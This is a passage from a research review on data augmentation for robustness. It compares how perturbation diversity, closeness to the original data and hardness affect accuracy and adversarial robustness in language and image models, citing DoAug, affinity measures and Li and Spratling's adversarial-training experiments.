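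| All three, with 5% random tokens | 3.805 |

Random tokens and distant targets each worked well alone, but combining them removed almost all of the benefit. Chen and colleagues explain that a model needs an intact context to predict a distant token, and random tokens damage that context. At a random-token rate of 15%, a run of five tokens stays intact only 44% of the time, compared with 77% at a rate of 5%.

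Combining the strongest single settings gave a worse result (3.879) than random tokens alone (3.841). Cutting the noise in the combination to 5% gave the best result, although 5% had been the weaker setting when used alone. So a developer can't choose the strength of each augmentation separately before combining them. An experiment that did so would seem to show that three kinds of augmentation are too many, when the problem was the amount of noise.

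Some of the interference was also temporary. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate at the end of training, the loss for random tokens with distant targets fell from 3.995 to 3.909. The three-way combination still had a lower loss than random tokens alone, at 3.792 against 3.826. However, it averaged 42.9% on five benchmarks, against 43.3% for distant targets alone, so the lower loss didn't bring a clear gain in accuracy. These tests all used ordinary text, so they didn't measure robustness to typos or paraphrases.

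Fine-tuning has less evidence of harmful interference. Sadrieh found conflicting gradients between templates, but a method that removed the conflict didn't raise average scores.

### The case for more diversity

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*, set out to make augmented text as varied as possible while keeping its labels correct. Their method, DoAug, first trains a small Llama model to paraphrase. It then trains the model on pairs of paraphrases to prefer the one whose embedding is further from that of the original sentence. DoAug keeps only the most distant paraphrases. It also scores the original examples by how much they matter to training, paraphrases the most important ones and drops the least important.

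Another language model judged 97% of the paraphrases to be valid. On 12 classification data sets with about 1,200 examples each, DoAug raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 10.52% in relative terms, compared with 6.76% for the next-best method. With DoAug, average accuracy rose from 67.6% to 73.6%. Nearly a third of the 10.52% comes from one data set, MNLI, where accuracy rose from 42.8% to 59.8%.

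Diversity alone may not explain the whole gain, because DoAug also chooses its examples carefully. Wang and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed, using two other models, GPT-2 and T5-large, on three data sets. The results below are averages over the six combinations of model and data set.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original examples | 67.0% |
| Selected examples without paraphrases | 69.1% |
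| Selected examples with ordinary paraphrases | 70.8% |
| Selected examples with diverse paraphrases (DoAug) | 71.7% |
| Randomly chosen examples with diverse paraphrases | 67.3% |

DoAug's steps for increasing diversity added 0.9 points of its total 4.7-point gain. Diverse paraphrases of randomly chosen examples gave almost no gain. Extra variety can therefore help when the labels stay correct, but most of DoAug's advantage comes from its other steps. Random word edits did nearly as well as the best rival paraphrasing method on the 12 data sets, with an average gain of 6.68%.

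DoAug also measures a different kind of diversity from most of the experiments in the first table. It uses one kind of perturbation, paraphrasing, and makes the paraphrases differ more from one another. All its tests were on clean inputs.

### Closeness, diversity and hardness

Wang and colleagues wanted their paraphrases to be diverse without drifting too far from the original data. They call this closeness affinity, and measure it by how little the average embedding of each class moves. The term comes from Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, who defined it through a model's accuracy. They train a model on clean data and compute

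$$\text{affinity} = \text{accuracy on altered inputs} - \text{accuracy on clean inputs}.$$

If the model scores 90% on clean images and 75% on rotated ones, the rotation has an affinity of −15 points. An affinity of zero means the augmentation doesn't change the model's accuracy.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured more than 200 image augmentations on each of two data sets. Affinity, their measure of how close augmented images are to the original data, did not reliably predict on its own which augmentations helped. Some with an affinity below −15 points still raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Among augmentations with similar affinity, the more diverse ones generally did better, and among those with similar diversity, the ones with higher affinity generally did better. When they varied the share of images rotated by 60 degrees, accuracy was highest at an intermediate share.

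Their measure of diversity is the training loss that remains at the end of training with the augmentation, not the number of kinds of change the augmentation makes. Wrong labels also raise the training loss, so a program that deletes "not" but keeps the original label could score as highly diverse. *DivAug* (2021) found that higher diversity tends to come with lower affinity and suggested there may be a "sweet spot" between them.

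Li and Spratling (2023) separated diversity from difficulty in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*. They adapted affinity into a measure of hardness, which is how much an augmentation lowers a model's accuracy under attack. They adjusted the strength of ten image transformations until all were about equally hard. During adversarial training, each image received one transformation drawn at random from a pool of zero to ten.

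As the pool grew, both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose at all three levels of hardness tested, with larger gains at the higher levels. Another experiment varied the strength of a single transformation while keeping its average strength the same. For almost all the transformations, a wider range of strengths improved clean accuracy.

Increasing hardness, by contrast, usually made the models more robust but less accurate on clean images. Beyond a certain point, both robustness and accuracy fell because the models could no longer fit the training data. That point depended heavily on the model's capacity. *AROID* (2023) reaches the same conclusion and presents a method that learns which augmentation to apply to each image, instead of using one strength for all of them.

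In ordinary experiments, diversity and difficulty often increase together. For example, adding paraphrases to a set of mild typos makes the data more varied and probably harder. If performance then falls, the drop may be due entirely to the added difficulty.

*AugMax* (2021) illustrates the difference between diverse and hard training images with pictures of how a network arranges them. Random mixtures of transformations spread each class over a wider region. Images from a worst-case attack are hard, but they cluster in a small area near the boundary between classes. AugMax mixes several random transformations and then searches for the mixing weights that raise the loss most, so its images are somewhat diverse and somewhat hard.

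A transformation that reduces robustness by itself can still improve it as part of a mixture. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested image transformations one at a time and found that only changing the contrast improved robustness, while three others clearly reduced it. Including those three in a varied pool still made the model more robust.

Diverse augmentation may help less when training data is plentiful. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added a million generated images to CIFAR-10 and found that elaborate augmentations, including Li and Spratling's, brought little further improvement. Pretrained language models are already trained on a vast amount of varied text, so a wider mix of augmentations may help them less than the image results suggest.

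### Which explanation fits which result

For prompt search, none of the five explanations has good support. Wrong labels may account for the weak result on SST-5, but they can't explain the result on summarization, because summaries have no labels to reverse. The good results on simplification count against any explanation based on the number of kinds of perturbation. The absence of the original texts is at least as plausible a cause of the weak results.

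The small loss of clean accuracy in the code models fits both the budget explanation and the regression example. An experiment that kept all the clean descriptions and added perturbed copies would help to distinguish the two. If the loss came from displacing clean text, it should disappear.

Gupta's larger mixture is the most likely example of a real conflict between kinds of perturbation, since neither wrong labels nor a shortage of examples explains why it did worse than the specialists. But the clear gaps all involve changed facts, so the result may not extend to typos and paraphrases. Training on the mixture also started from a single model and stopped after a set amount of data, so part of the gap may be due to unfinished learning.

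In the scoring models, a single heavily weighted method worked better against edits than the combination did, but the combination was far better against inserted sentences. The total weight seems to be limited, so the developer can put more of it on one threat or spread it over several. The instruction-tuning results don't show which explanation is right, because Alajrami and colleagues used the same six kinds of perturbation throughout.

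The DAT results suggest that the quality of the added examples matters, since 16 ineffective wordings protected the model no better than one effective wording. The extra refusals in DAT and MixAT models come mainly from the optimised shifts, so they are a side effect of hard training examples rather than varied ones.

None of the experiments in the first table tests Tramèr and Boneh's conflict on text that readers can still understand, or isolates the regression effect in a language model. They also don't measure whether the interference Chen and colleagues found in pretraining also weakens protection against perturbed inputs.

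Li and Spratling's experiment should also be adapted to text. A researcher could adjust typos, synonyms, paraphrases and layouts until each lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 5 points, then train on one, two or all four kinds, with the same number of clean and perturbed examples each time. People would have to check the labels, because an edit that changes the right answer also lowers accuracy and would be mistaken for one that only makes the question harder.
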